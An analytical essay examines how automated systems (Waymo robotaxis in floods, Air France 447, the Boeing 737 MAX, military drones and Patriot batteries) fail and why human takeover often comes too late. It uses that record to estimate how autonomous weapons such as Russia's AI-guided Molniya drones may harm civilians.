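If driving into deep water is 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever the probability of deep water is above 1 percent. On a fast road, a sudden stop risks a collision from behind. If that risk makes deep water only 10 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold rises to 9 percent. Software that overestimates the harm of stopping, or underestimates the probability of deep water because the surface hides the depth, will drive on when it should stop. It is not publicly known whether Waymo's software weighs harms this way, but any system that detects a hazard needs some rule for acting on it.

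The limits on operating conditions had also allowed the car onto the road that day. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars after defect allows vehicle to* reported that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area and that the airport recorded 4.42 inches of rain. Floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo in the city earlier that month, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

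Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles that ran the software. Such a recall changes the software or its settings and need not take cars off the road. On the day of the accident, the company narrowed the approved operating conditions, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This interim measure compensated for the cars' poor response to floods by making them less likely to encounter flooding. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), dated 11 May, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still in development and told Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

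In early May a Waymo in Austin made the opposite error. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that the car stopped for water on the road and blocked a lane, and that witnesses said human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble.

Waymo cars still drove into floodwater after the tighter limits took effect. On 20 May, a month later, one in Atlanta drove a newspaper reporter through flooded streets several times and then left the reporter stranded. Another stalled on North Avenue with water almost up to its headlights. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo then paused its service in Atlanta, Nashville and four cities in Texas. It is not clear why the limits failed. They were aimed at higher-speed roads and may not have covered slower city streets,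 or the rain may have arrived faster than the weather controls could respond.

Waymo did not resume passenger rides in San Antonio until September. By then it had adjusted its weather alerts to react faster and updated its software to better detect and route around floodwater, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

On 18 November a storm brought 58.7 millimetres of rain to central San Francisco, the most for that date since 1918. Waymo had watched the forecast and, hours in advance, reduced its fleet, but it did not suspend the service until after 11 in the morning. By the mayor's count, at least five cars stopped on flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One was at a flooded junction with a passenger on board, and Waymo's staff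 tried for half an hour before they managed to steer it remotely into the right-hand lane.

The accounts do not establish whether the software stopped these cars or the water disabled them. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026) describes them as "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water, while CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* calls one of them disabled. If the software stopped them, they avoided the mistake made in San Antonio but still stopped in a bad place. A car that stops before the water can turn round, but in a flooded junction it blocks other traffic, possibly including fire engines, and may be stuck there if the water rises.

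Five days later, with more storms and unusually high tides in the forecast, Waymo suspended the service at four in the morning, before the worst of the weather. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company wanted to leave the roads clear for emergency crews. This is how a limit on operating conditions should work, but it depends on a good forecast and on being able to wait, which a taxi company can do more easily than an army under attack.

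### Crash rates and the weather they leave out

These failures come from a fleet with a good overall record. Based on Waymo's own data from 170 million miles without a human driver, its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* (2026). That is about 92 percent fewer such crashes. Flood incidents are also rare relative to the number of trips. At half a million trips a week, the cars would have made about 15 million trips between the San Antonio flood and the November storm, with about ten known cases of cars stuck or halted in water.

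Neither figure measures safety in bad weather, because Waymo takes its cars off the road when the weather is worst. Human drivers' crash rates include crashes in those conditions. Besides the pauses in 2026, Waymo stopped its San Francisco service in December 2025 after a flash flood warning, as KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported.

This selection effect is probably too small to explain the 92 percent. In a hypothetical example, people drive 98 percent of their miles in ordinary weather, where they have 2 crashes per million miles, and 2 percent in severe storms, where they have 6. Their average is 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 6 = 2.08. A robotaxi that is as safe as a person in ordinary weather and never drives in storms would have a rate of 2.00, which is about 4 percent lower only because it avoids storms.

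The selection matters much more for predicting how the cars would do in a storm. In the example, a robotaxi that would crash ten times as often as a person in severe weather has the same published rate as one that would never crash there, because neither drives in it. A fleet does drive some storm miles when rain arrives early, but too few to establish how safe the cars are in storms. If 1 percent of Waymo's 170 million miles had been in heavy rain, that would be 1.7 million miles. By a standard rule of thumb, if no event occurs in n miles, the rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Zero deaths in 1.7 million miles would therefore be compatible with up to 176 deaths per 100 million miles, about 150 times the US average.

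Other differences in exposure also distort the comparison. Waymo opened in Denver in September 2026 but was still testing its cars in snow in late November, so its record is of little use for judging safety on winter roads. In the same month it withdrew from freeways everywhere, after California barred it from them for reasons unrelated to weather. The withdrawal changed the mix of roads its cars drive on. A count of pedestrian crashes also leaves out the empty car in Salado Creek and the cars that blocked junctions in San Francisco.

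*A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles, separating them by light and other circumstances. Vehicles with automated driving had lower odds of a crash than human-driven ones in most comparable situations, but their odds were 5.25 times as high at dawn and dusk and 1.98 times as high in turns.

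The study compared crashes with other crashes, not with miles driven, so it cannot show that self-driving cars crash five times as often per mile at dusk, which is how readers often interpret the first number. Suppose, for example, that human drivers and automated cars each cover the same distance, with equal shares of it at dawn and dusk.

| | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes at dawn or dusk | 40 | 18 |
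| Crashes at other times | 960 | 82 |
| Odds that a crash falls at dawn or dusk | 0.042 | 0.220 |

The odds ratio is about 5.3, close to the study's result, yet the automated cars have fewer than half as many crashes at dawn and dusk as the human drivers. A high ratio shows that automated cars lose some of their advantage in poor light or do more of their driving at dawn and dusk, not that they are worse than human drivers. The crashes involved earlier generations of cars and software, so the ratio is a poor guide to the fleets of 2026.

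There is not even an approximate crash rate for Tesla, because nobody outside the company knows how many miles its millions of cars drove on FSD in fog, glare or dust. Tesla also told the regulator that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes consistently, so the count of nine crashes may be too low. In its July letter, the regulator asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would allow a crash rate for FSD as a whole. It does not ask Tesla to split those miles by visibility, so a rate for fog would still be missing.

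## Human takeover in aircraft cockpits and air defence

When driver assistance such as Tesla's fails in fog, the driver must take over. Many proposals for autonomous weapons similarly rely on a person who watches the weapon and steps in. Aviation has depended on such takeovers for decades, and accident investigators have recorded, sometimes second by second, why they succeed or fail.

To rescue a failing system, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and act. The rescue works only if

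t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(harm)

where t(harm) is the time from the start of the failure to the point at which nobody can prevent the damage.

The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, distinguishes three arrangements. With a person "in the loop", the system waits for approval after each task. With a person "on the loop", it carries on unless the supervisor halts it. With a person "out of the loop", nobody can intervene in time. The damage a failing system can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it runs before someone corrects it. If an automatic gun starts misidentifying targets and fires at a new one every 10 seconds, a supervisor who needs 40 seconds to work out what is happening will stop it after about four wrong attacks. A person who has to approve each shot could in principle prevent them all.

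Automation can also make it harder for a human to take over. UNIDIR cites aerospace research in which more autonomous machines sometimes increased operators' mental workload and left them struggling to understand what the system was doing. Operators may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot, at about 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The account below follows the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigators.

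An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, tubes that face into the oncoming air. The pressure in the tube is higher than in the surrounding air, and the difference grows roughly with the square of the speed. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes, and one displayed speed fell from about 275 to 60 knots. This drop corresponds to a loss of about 95 percent of the pressure difference, although the aircraft had hardly slowed down. The aircraft had three speed measurements, but ice disturbed all of them within about a minute, which is known as a common-cause failure. The software detected that the speeds disagreed and disconnected the autopilot.

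| Time (UTC) | After disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 s | The autopilot disconnects. One copilot takes the controls and soon raises the nose |
| 2:10:16 | 11 s | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | 31 s | The left speed display is correct again |
| 2:10:51 | 46 s | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds |
| about 2:11:42 | 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. The aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
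| 2:14:28 | 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

The left speed display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby display for 54 and the right one for at most 61. The aircraft was still flying normally when the autopilot disconnected. In moderate turbulence, its control software would have more or less held level flight, and the copilot needed to make only small corrections to keep the wings level. Instead, the copilot raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, lost speed and stalled, meaning that the air met the wings at too steep an angle for them to produce enough lift. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft had left its safe range of speeds and angles.

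The copilots noticed the failure at once but did not understand it. No message on their screens clearly showed that the speed readings disagreed, and neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. Neither had practised that procedure, or manual flying, at high altitude. They never mentioned the stall warning, which may have seemed unreliable because it had sounded briefly just after the disconnection. The flight director, a pair of bars that show a pilot where to steer, kept disappearing and reappearing, and at times indicated that the nose should go up.

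The stall warning then became misleading. The software rejected measurements of the wing's angle whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, and without them it could not sound the warning. When the copilot lowered the nose, which was correct, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, the copilot reacted by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

In May 2026 a Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Paris-Rio crash, reversing their 2023 acquittal. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes behind the pilots' actions. Both companies plan to appeal, as dpa-AFX's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026) reports. The question of criminal guilt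 therefore remains open, but the safety problem is clearer. Crews in earlier incidents had repeatedly failed to apply the airspeed procedure, yet the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators considered the risk under control because the procedure existed. An army would make a similar mistake if it assumed a weapon was safe because its manual included a procedure for the operator to intervene.

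### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the two 737 MAX crashes, the automation kept acting on false data instead of handing over to the pilots. Weather was not the cause. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, records that the pilots of Lion Air flight 610 described the weather as good before they took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board.

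The aircraft on Lion Air Flight 610 had a program called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had one of these sensors on each side, but MCAS relied on only one. Investigators listed this reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). The two sensors' readings differed by about 21 degrees throughout the flight, so comparing them could have revealed the fault.

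KNKT's chronology lists 21 activations of MCAS, the automatic system that pushed the aircraft's nose down, in just over five minutes. The pilots countered every one by moving the tail back with a switch on the controls. Shortly before the first activation, the first officer found the checklist for unreliable airspeed after searching for about a minute, and was still reading it two and a half minutes later. The checklist did not address the main danger. The captain then asked the first officer to take over. Twelve seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down for another eight seconds, and the aircraft soon crashed into the sea.

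Boeing had followed official guidance that pilots would respond to such a change within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Even a quick response would not have been enough if they had only countered each movement, because they needed to switch off the motor that moved the tail.

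The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit warned the crew that the aircraft was diving. The captain switched off the motor that was moving the tail, and the crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight. They did not know about MCAS either, since the manuals and training left it out. The captain's log entry mentioned neither the uncommanded tail movements nor the switches that had stopped them, so the engineer who worked on the aircraft that night lacked the most useful information about the fault.

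The second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, also followed false readings from one sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2023) concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane. Ethiopian investigators blamed electrical faults. If the NTSB is right, a natural obstacle started the accident, though not weather. Both agencies agree that MCAS played a part, but FlightGlobal reports that they disagree on whether the pilots could have saved the aircraft. The NTSB believes the existing procedures would have been enough, while the Ethiopian inquiry suggested that the aircraft was unrecoverable. The NTSB also notes that Boeing had sent all operators information about MCAS four months before the crash, so written information did not guarantee that pilots could save the aircraft.

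A small attack drone with a single camera has the same weakness as MCAS, which is that it relies on one sensor. If it mistakes a tractor for a tank, it may steer towards the tractor without giving any alarm, and a supervisor would have to spot the error without help.

### Accidents with military drones

Most large US military drones have remote pilots, so their accidents show how well people manage an aircraft without being on board. The main public sources do not give the share of accidents caused by weather or lost radio links, and their figures for human error vary widely.

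*Review of U.S. Army Unmanned Aerial Systems Accident Reports* (Feltman, Curry and Kelley, 2018) covers 288 accidents from fiscal years 2011 to 2015. The official reports attributed 69, or 24 percent, to human error. An earlier review it cites put the figure at about 60 percent across the US armed services. For the Gray Eagle, a large armed drone, the U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* gives an average of 41 percent over five years. These figures cover different aircraft, periods and degrees of damage, so they do not show a trend.

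These accident counts also do not separate human error from natural causes. In one of the U.S. Army's examples of human error, a crew disregarded an ice warning and did not de-ice the drone, which then could not produce enough lift to take off. In another, the crew had not loaded the terrain data, and the drone flew into the ground. Feltman and colleagues linked 13 of their 69 cases to poor planning and lost awareness, which often ended in a collision with terrain. Ten of the 13 happened in Afghanistan, and the planning errors mostly concerned height above mountains. A count by natural cause would list many of these accidents under ice or terrain.

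Accidents involving lost links are similarly hard to attribute to a single cause. Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* lists lost links among the key factors in Predator and Reaper accidents but does not give their share. The U.S. Army describes a crew that failed to load the correct settings for a lost link. If that drone loses its link and crashes, both the lost link and the crew's error are causes. The Washington Post's *War zones* counted more than 400 major crashes of large US military drones since 2001 and attributed them to mechanical breakdowns, human error, bad weather and other causes.

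Accident rates were high when the drones were new and fell as crews gained experience. In fiscal year 2017 the Reaper had four accidents of the most serious class in 292,000 flight hours, or 1.4 per 100,000 hours. This rate covers lost or badly damaged aircraft and excludes attacks on the wrong people by drones that flew without faults.

Accident statistics are also a poor measure of successful takeovers. In 2025 a damaged wire cut off a Reaper's fuel system over the Middle East. White (2026), in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*, reports that the crew flew it remotely without power for nearly ten minutes and made a forced landing. The drone was a loss, but the crew controlled where it came down. The Reaper had a working link and enough height to glide, which a small attack drone near its target does not have.

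### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them by computer and shoots them down. In 2003, during the Iraq War, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, though weather caused neither accident.

The first was a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March, local time. Both crew members died. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria were meant to cover many such missiles from around the world, and were so broad that an aircraft beginning its descent could match them. The Tornado also failed to answer the battery's electronic "friend or foe" query, probably because a power supply had failed without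 triggering a cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded one of the codes that all coalition aircraft used.

The Ministry of Defence lists eight contributory factors, none of which is weather. One is "autonomous" operation, which here means that the battery lacked a direct connection to its headquarters. The soldiers themselves launched the missile, so Patriot was not acting as an autonomous weapon.

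The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it. FlightGlobal calls the operators "newly trained", while the Ministry of Defence describes them as fully trained, and both may be true. US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

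The second accident killed US Navy pilot Nathan White as he was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, *Patriot missile*, 2004). According to the AI Incident Database, a human approved firing after a misclassification.

Human approval did not prevent the Tornado accident because the soldiers had little information except what came from the computer. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air traffic. A supervisor can catch a computer's mistake only with information that the computer lacks or has misread.

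Bad weather can make it harder for a drone's supervisor to notice when the software picks the wrong target. In a hypothetical example, the software picks the wrong target in 2 percent of attacks in clear air, and a supervisor watching the drone's video catches 80 percent of these mistakes. That leaves 0.4 percent of attacks on the wrong target. In fog, the software is wrong in 10 percent of attacks, and the supervisor, who sees the same foggy video, catches only 30 percent of the mistakes. The share of attacks on the wrong target rises to 7 percent, more than 17 times the share in clear air, although the software makes only five times as many mistakes.

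After the shootdowns, Patriot operators still had physical access to their equipment and could disable it to prevent more, as Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* points out. Disabling a faulty weapon limits how many people it can kill, but cannot save the first victims. Switching off Patriot would also have left troops exposed to real missiles. Despite the two accidents, a Pentagon advisory board called Patriot a "substantial success", according to MIT Technology Review.

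The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted a false classification, while the pilots of Air France 447 ignored a correct stall warning. Telling operators to trust automation less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the Air France pilots. Operators need to know when a warning or classification is reliable, and they can learn this only from realistic practice that includes false alarms.

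### How far the evidence applies to weapons

Accidents with cars and aircraft are good evidence of how automated systems fail and why people do not correct the failures. Ice, fog and false sensor data affect weapons in much the same way. But the accident rates do not apply to weapons, which operate under different conditions. The table compares the time people had to intervene in these accidents with the time they might have with an attack drone.

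| Case | Time to intervene | Information that could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Less than 1 minute before the aircraft left its safe range | Displays of altitude and nose angle |
| Lion Air 610 | About 10 minutes | The second sensor's readings and the movements of the tail |
| Patriot and the Tornado | About 1 minute | Little beyond the radar screen |
| Drone that recognises a target at 500 metres and flies at 100 km/h | 18 seconds | The drone's own video, if the link holds |

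Taking over an attack drone is likely to be harder than taking over in a cockpit, even for a well-trained operator. The pilots and the Patriot crew were beside their controls, but a drone operator depends on a radio link that hills or jamming can cut. Defense One notes that a software "kill switch" works only if the link holds and the weapon still responds to commands. The possible damage from one-way drones also depends on how many are in the air. If 50 drones have the same fault and nobody can recall them, they could make 50 wrong attacks before anyone learns of the first.

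Stopping is also more complicated for a weapon. A car can usually pull over, and an airliner can hold its height while the pilots read a checklist. A drone that lands or runs out of power leaves a live warhead on the ground. Its one advantage is that nobody is on board, so it can deliberately crash in an empty field, but a drone that has drifted off course in the wind may be unable to locate one.

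Stopping is more dangerous when there is an enemy. A robotaxi that stops needlessly before a shallow puddle usually loses a few minutes, but a Patriot crew that holds its fire against a real missile may die. If the crew considers shooting down a friendly aircraft and missing a missile equally bad, it should fire whenever the target seems more likely to be a missile. Even a crew that follows this rule will sometimes shoot down friendly aircraft. An enemy can also choose to attack in fog, when both the software and its supervisors can detect less.

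Weapons have no equivalent of the millions of miles that robotaxis drive in ordinary use. If an army flew 1,000 realistic tests without a wrong attack, the true rate of wrong attacks could still be as high as 0.3 percent by the 3/n rule. At 1,500 launches a month, the upper end of the reported Russian figure, that rate would mean four or five wrong attacks a month.

Investigators also learn less from each military accident. The BEA recovered Air France 447's recorders from a depth of 3,900 metres almost two years after the crash, read 1,300 kinds of flight data and made 41 safety recommendations. By contrast, the US Air Force last updated its public accident data for the Reaper in fiscal year 2021, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off*. The Tornado inquiry shows that armed forces can investigate thoroughly and publish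 the causes. However, the victims belonged to an ally, and investigators had the aircraft's wreckage and data recorder, whereas they seldom have either when a drone explodes behind enemy lines.

Autonomous weapons can be less dangerous than the civil record suggests, because an army can restrict them to places where few or no civilians live, while a robotaxi works among pedestrians all day. Scharre gives undersea warfare as an example, and thinks autonomous weapons could probably be used lawfully against military vehicles where no civilians are present, within tight limits of time and area. If a human takeover fails in such places, the army may lose a weapon or kill friendly soldiers, but it is unlikely to kill civilians.

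Missions can also be short, and a person usually decides on each launch. A drone that flies ten kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour arrives after six minutes, probably in much the same weather its crew saw at launch. If there is fog before launch, the crew can wait or choose another weapon, and they have far more time to think than a supervisor has during the attack. This protection is weaker when a drone flies for hours or circles while waiting for a target, because fog may form or a family may drive into the area after the last human decision.

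## How these failures kill civilians

Autonomous weapons can fail in several ways that kill civilians. A weapon may aim at the intended target but hit something beside it, or its software may mistake a civilian object for a target. It may also stray and attack the wrong place, or land without exploding, then detonate later and kill whoever finds it.

### Missing the intended target

A small error at the end of a flight is enough to make a drone miss its target. If glare or fog hides a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour for the last second of a dive, and the drone flies straight on, it hits about 11 metres from the truck. A miss of that size seldom harms bystanders in open country, but on a village street the drone can hit a home.

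In the best-documented case of civilian deaths from a drone that picked its own target, the drone also missed that target. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city 14 kilometres from the front. Kramer (2026) investigated the strike for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, and most other accounts retell that investigation.

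The operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. They loaded it with terrain images for following landmarks and software trained to recognise certain kinds of object. They did not mark an individual target. Near the station, the software chose the final target, "most likely" propane tanks, according to the Ukrainian experts and officials Kramer interviewed.

The drone struck the wall of an apartment building before it could reach the tanks and exploded near people sheltering there, according to the Hindustan Times. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. On the day of the attack, RBC-Ukraine reported two dead and nine wounded.

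### The evidence from Zaporizhzhia

Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from this strike and from others in the city. Their findings differ in how much they prove.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas, and no radio signals from a group of about six drones | No pilot was steering by radio | The drones could have flown a pre-set route |
| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars | The drones could analyse pictures on board | Navigation by terrain images also needs a camera and a computer |
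| Unencrypted code listing kinds of target | The software could recognise and attack objects such as propane tanks | What the software selected in the last seconds |

Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă”*, a Romanian translation of the investigation, includes the argument that a drone on a pre-set route would not need an Nvidia chip. The terrain images on the module weaken this argument, because a drone could use them to follow a pre-set route without choosing anything. The remaining evidence is the code, which the public knows only from the Ukrainian officials' description.

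Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside two recovered drones were Jetson Orins. However, *NYT* (2026), a summary by the independent Russian news site Meduza, notes that the published article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. As of late August, Russian authorities had not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026). Russia may know more than it has said, since its reconnaissance drones often film strikes.

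Together, the findings make it likely that the drone could choose a target by itself, but it may have had little choice, because a single petrol station has few propane tanks. If the operators meant it to hit those particular tanks, the drone might count as only semi-autonomous under the US directive. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert quoted by Kramer, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool".

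### Why the drone missed

Nobody has publicly explained the miss. Kramer writes that the drone hit the wall as it tried to navigate towards the station. The Insider reports that it failed to manoeuvre around a building, and *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) states that it failed to clear one. These descriptions are all based on the same investigation, so their agreement adds little evidence. None of them mentions the weather.

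The building's position in the drone's path does not establish that terrain caused the miss. The drone may have matched the ground to the wrong part of its stored images, or recognised the tanks too late to turn. A gust or earlier damage could also have made it miss. The flight path and the wind at that hour might narrow down the cause. Until someone publishes them, the strike is evidence that an autonomous drone can miss in a city and kill people, but not that fog, wind or glare can cause such a miss.

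People chose to send the drone to a petrol station. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres, for reasons that remain unclear. Such attacks predate the use of autonomous drones. Militarnyi's *Enemy FPV Drone Attacks Civilian Facility in Zaporizhzhia* (2025) reports that a first-person-view drone, which a pilot normally steers by video, hit the gas module of a petrol station in the city in April 2025 and started a fire.

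Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths, given that the operators had selected a category of target and not a victim. But they had also selected the city and the station, so the attack on a civilian site was deliberate even though the drone missed by accident. Better navigation would not have made the attack safe, because the drone would then have exploded among propane tanks close to an apartment building, perhaps with more victims.

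### Wrong objects, wrong places and unexploded warheads

A drone may fly and aim accurately but still hit a civilian object because its software mistook it for a target. Snow on a tractor or glare on a wet road can cause this mistake. A correct match can be just as deadly for civilians, because a target profile describes what an object looks like, not who is using it. For example, a military truck would still match its profile while evacuating villagers.

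Some users don't set a narrow target profile. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes a Ukrainian test two years earlier in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy as saying of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

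With such an instruction, the software hardly needs to tell a soldier from a farmer, so the safety of civilians depends almost entirely on the area being empty of them and the drones staying inside it. A drone that drifts off course in a crosswind could carry out the same instruction in a village.

People in the path of a stray weapon are less likely to have taken precautions. Families near a known target may have left or prepared a shelter, while those several kilometres away may have done neither. Missiles have even strayed across borders and killed people.

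Attempts to protect a site can also change where a drone comes down. Residents of Zaporizhzhia have begun to hang plastic sheets at an angle over gas tanks to confuse the recognition software, according to *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, from the Slovenian news site 24ur. The sheets may well save the tanks, but a drone that finds no tank still carries a warhead and must come down somewhere by the time its battery runs out. It isn't publicly known whether the Russian drones then dive at the programmed position, look for something else or fly on.

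A warhead that fails to explode can kill long after the attack. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that some of the AI-guided drones Russia tested did not detonate and stayed intact. Censor.NET's *In Zaporizhzhia, sappers defused Russian "Molniya" drone that got tangled* describes another case, in which a Molniya hung undetonated in high-voltage wires above a road. Police stopped traffic while specialists made it safe. Such drones can carry 3 to 10 kilograms of explosive, with a warhead full of metal fragments. Censor.NET does not report whether this one was autonomous or what steered it into the wires, but the danger to people on the road would have been the same.

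Deep snow and soft mud can add to this danger by cushioning the impact, so a fuze that needs a hard knock may not go off. New snow can then hide the unexploded drone until the thaw. The drone endangers everyone who comes near it until somebody clears it. If the chance that a person comes within reach is 1 percent a day, the chance that this happens at least once in 90 days is about 60 percent.

### A simple estimate

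A rough formula gives the number of misses that endanger people:

incidents = launches × chance of a miss × chance that people are within the blast

Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones, 10 percent of them miss, and 5 percent of the misses explode near people. That makes 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 5 incidents. If fog doubles the miss rate to 20 percent, there are 10. All numbers in this estimate are illustrative because the real ones are not public. An incident may kill nobody or several people, so the formula does not estimate deaths.

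The last factor must be the chance that people are near a drone that misses, not near an average drone. Towns have more people and more walls and wires to hit, so misses are more likely where there are people. The next example has the same averages but separates towns from open country.

| | Open country | Towns | All launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a miss | 5% | 30% | 10% |
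| Chance that people are within the blast | 1% | 21% | 5% |
| Incidents | 0.4 | 12.6 | 13 |

Multiplying the averages gives 5 incidents, while the separate calculation gives 13, nearly all in towns. An army that measured its misses over fields and used the result to plan attacks in a city would badly underestimate the danger.

Hits can kill bystanders too. If people are within the blast in 5 percent of both hits and misses, the 900 hits in the first example endanger people 45 times and the misses 5 times. Fog changes where some of the weapons explode, so the counts become 40 and 10, but the total stays at 50.

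The result is different for an army that picks isolated targets. If people are near only 0.5 percent of its hits but still near 5 percent of its misses, then in clear air 900 hits cause 4.5 incidents and 100 misses cause 5, a total of 9.5. In fog, 800 hits cause 4 incidents and 200 misses cause 10, a total of 14. Bad weather therefore adds most to the danger when the attacker chooses targets away from civilians. When the target is a petrol station beside an apartment building, the choice of target matters more than whether the weapon misses.

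### The Minab school strike

The deadliest recent case that people connect with military AI had a different cause. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Air Force Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives a toll of at least 168.

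The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and US target data still listed it as a military site. Satellite images show that by 2017 it had separate entrances and was walled off from the base, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

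Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation described further failures to the Los Angeles Times. They said the order to hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours left little time for checks. US Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Some staff expected Maven, the targeting software, to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

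In another account, people who ignored warnings bear more of the blame. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but officials bypassed them for "expediency". The two accounts may concern different software, which the full investigation could clarify. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

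Weather and terrain play no role in any of these accounts. The accounts also don't describe an autonomous weapon, since people approved the target and the missiles apparently hit the place they were aimed at. A heated lens or a wind limit would not have helped in Minab. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, and the people who maintain and check target lists would have to fix that failure.

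Old data can make an autonomous weapon's accident worse. The users of a search drone rely on a database when they decide that an area contains no civilians. If the data is out of date and civilians are there, a drone that mistakes a barn for a target may destroy an occupied barn instead of an empty one.

### Whether people would do better

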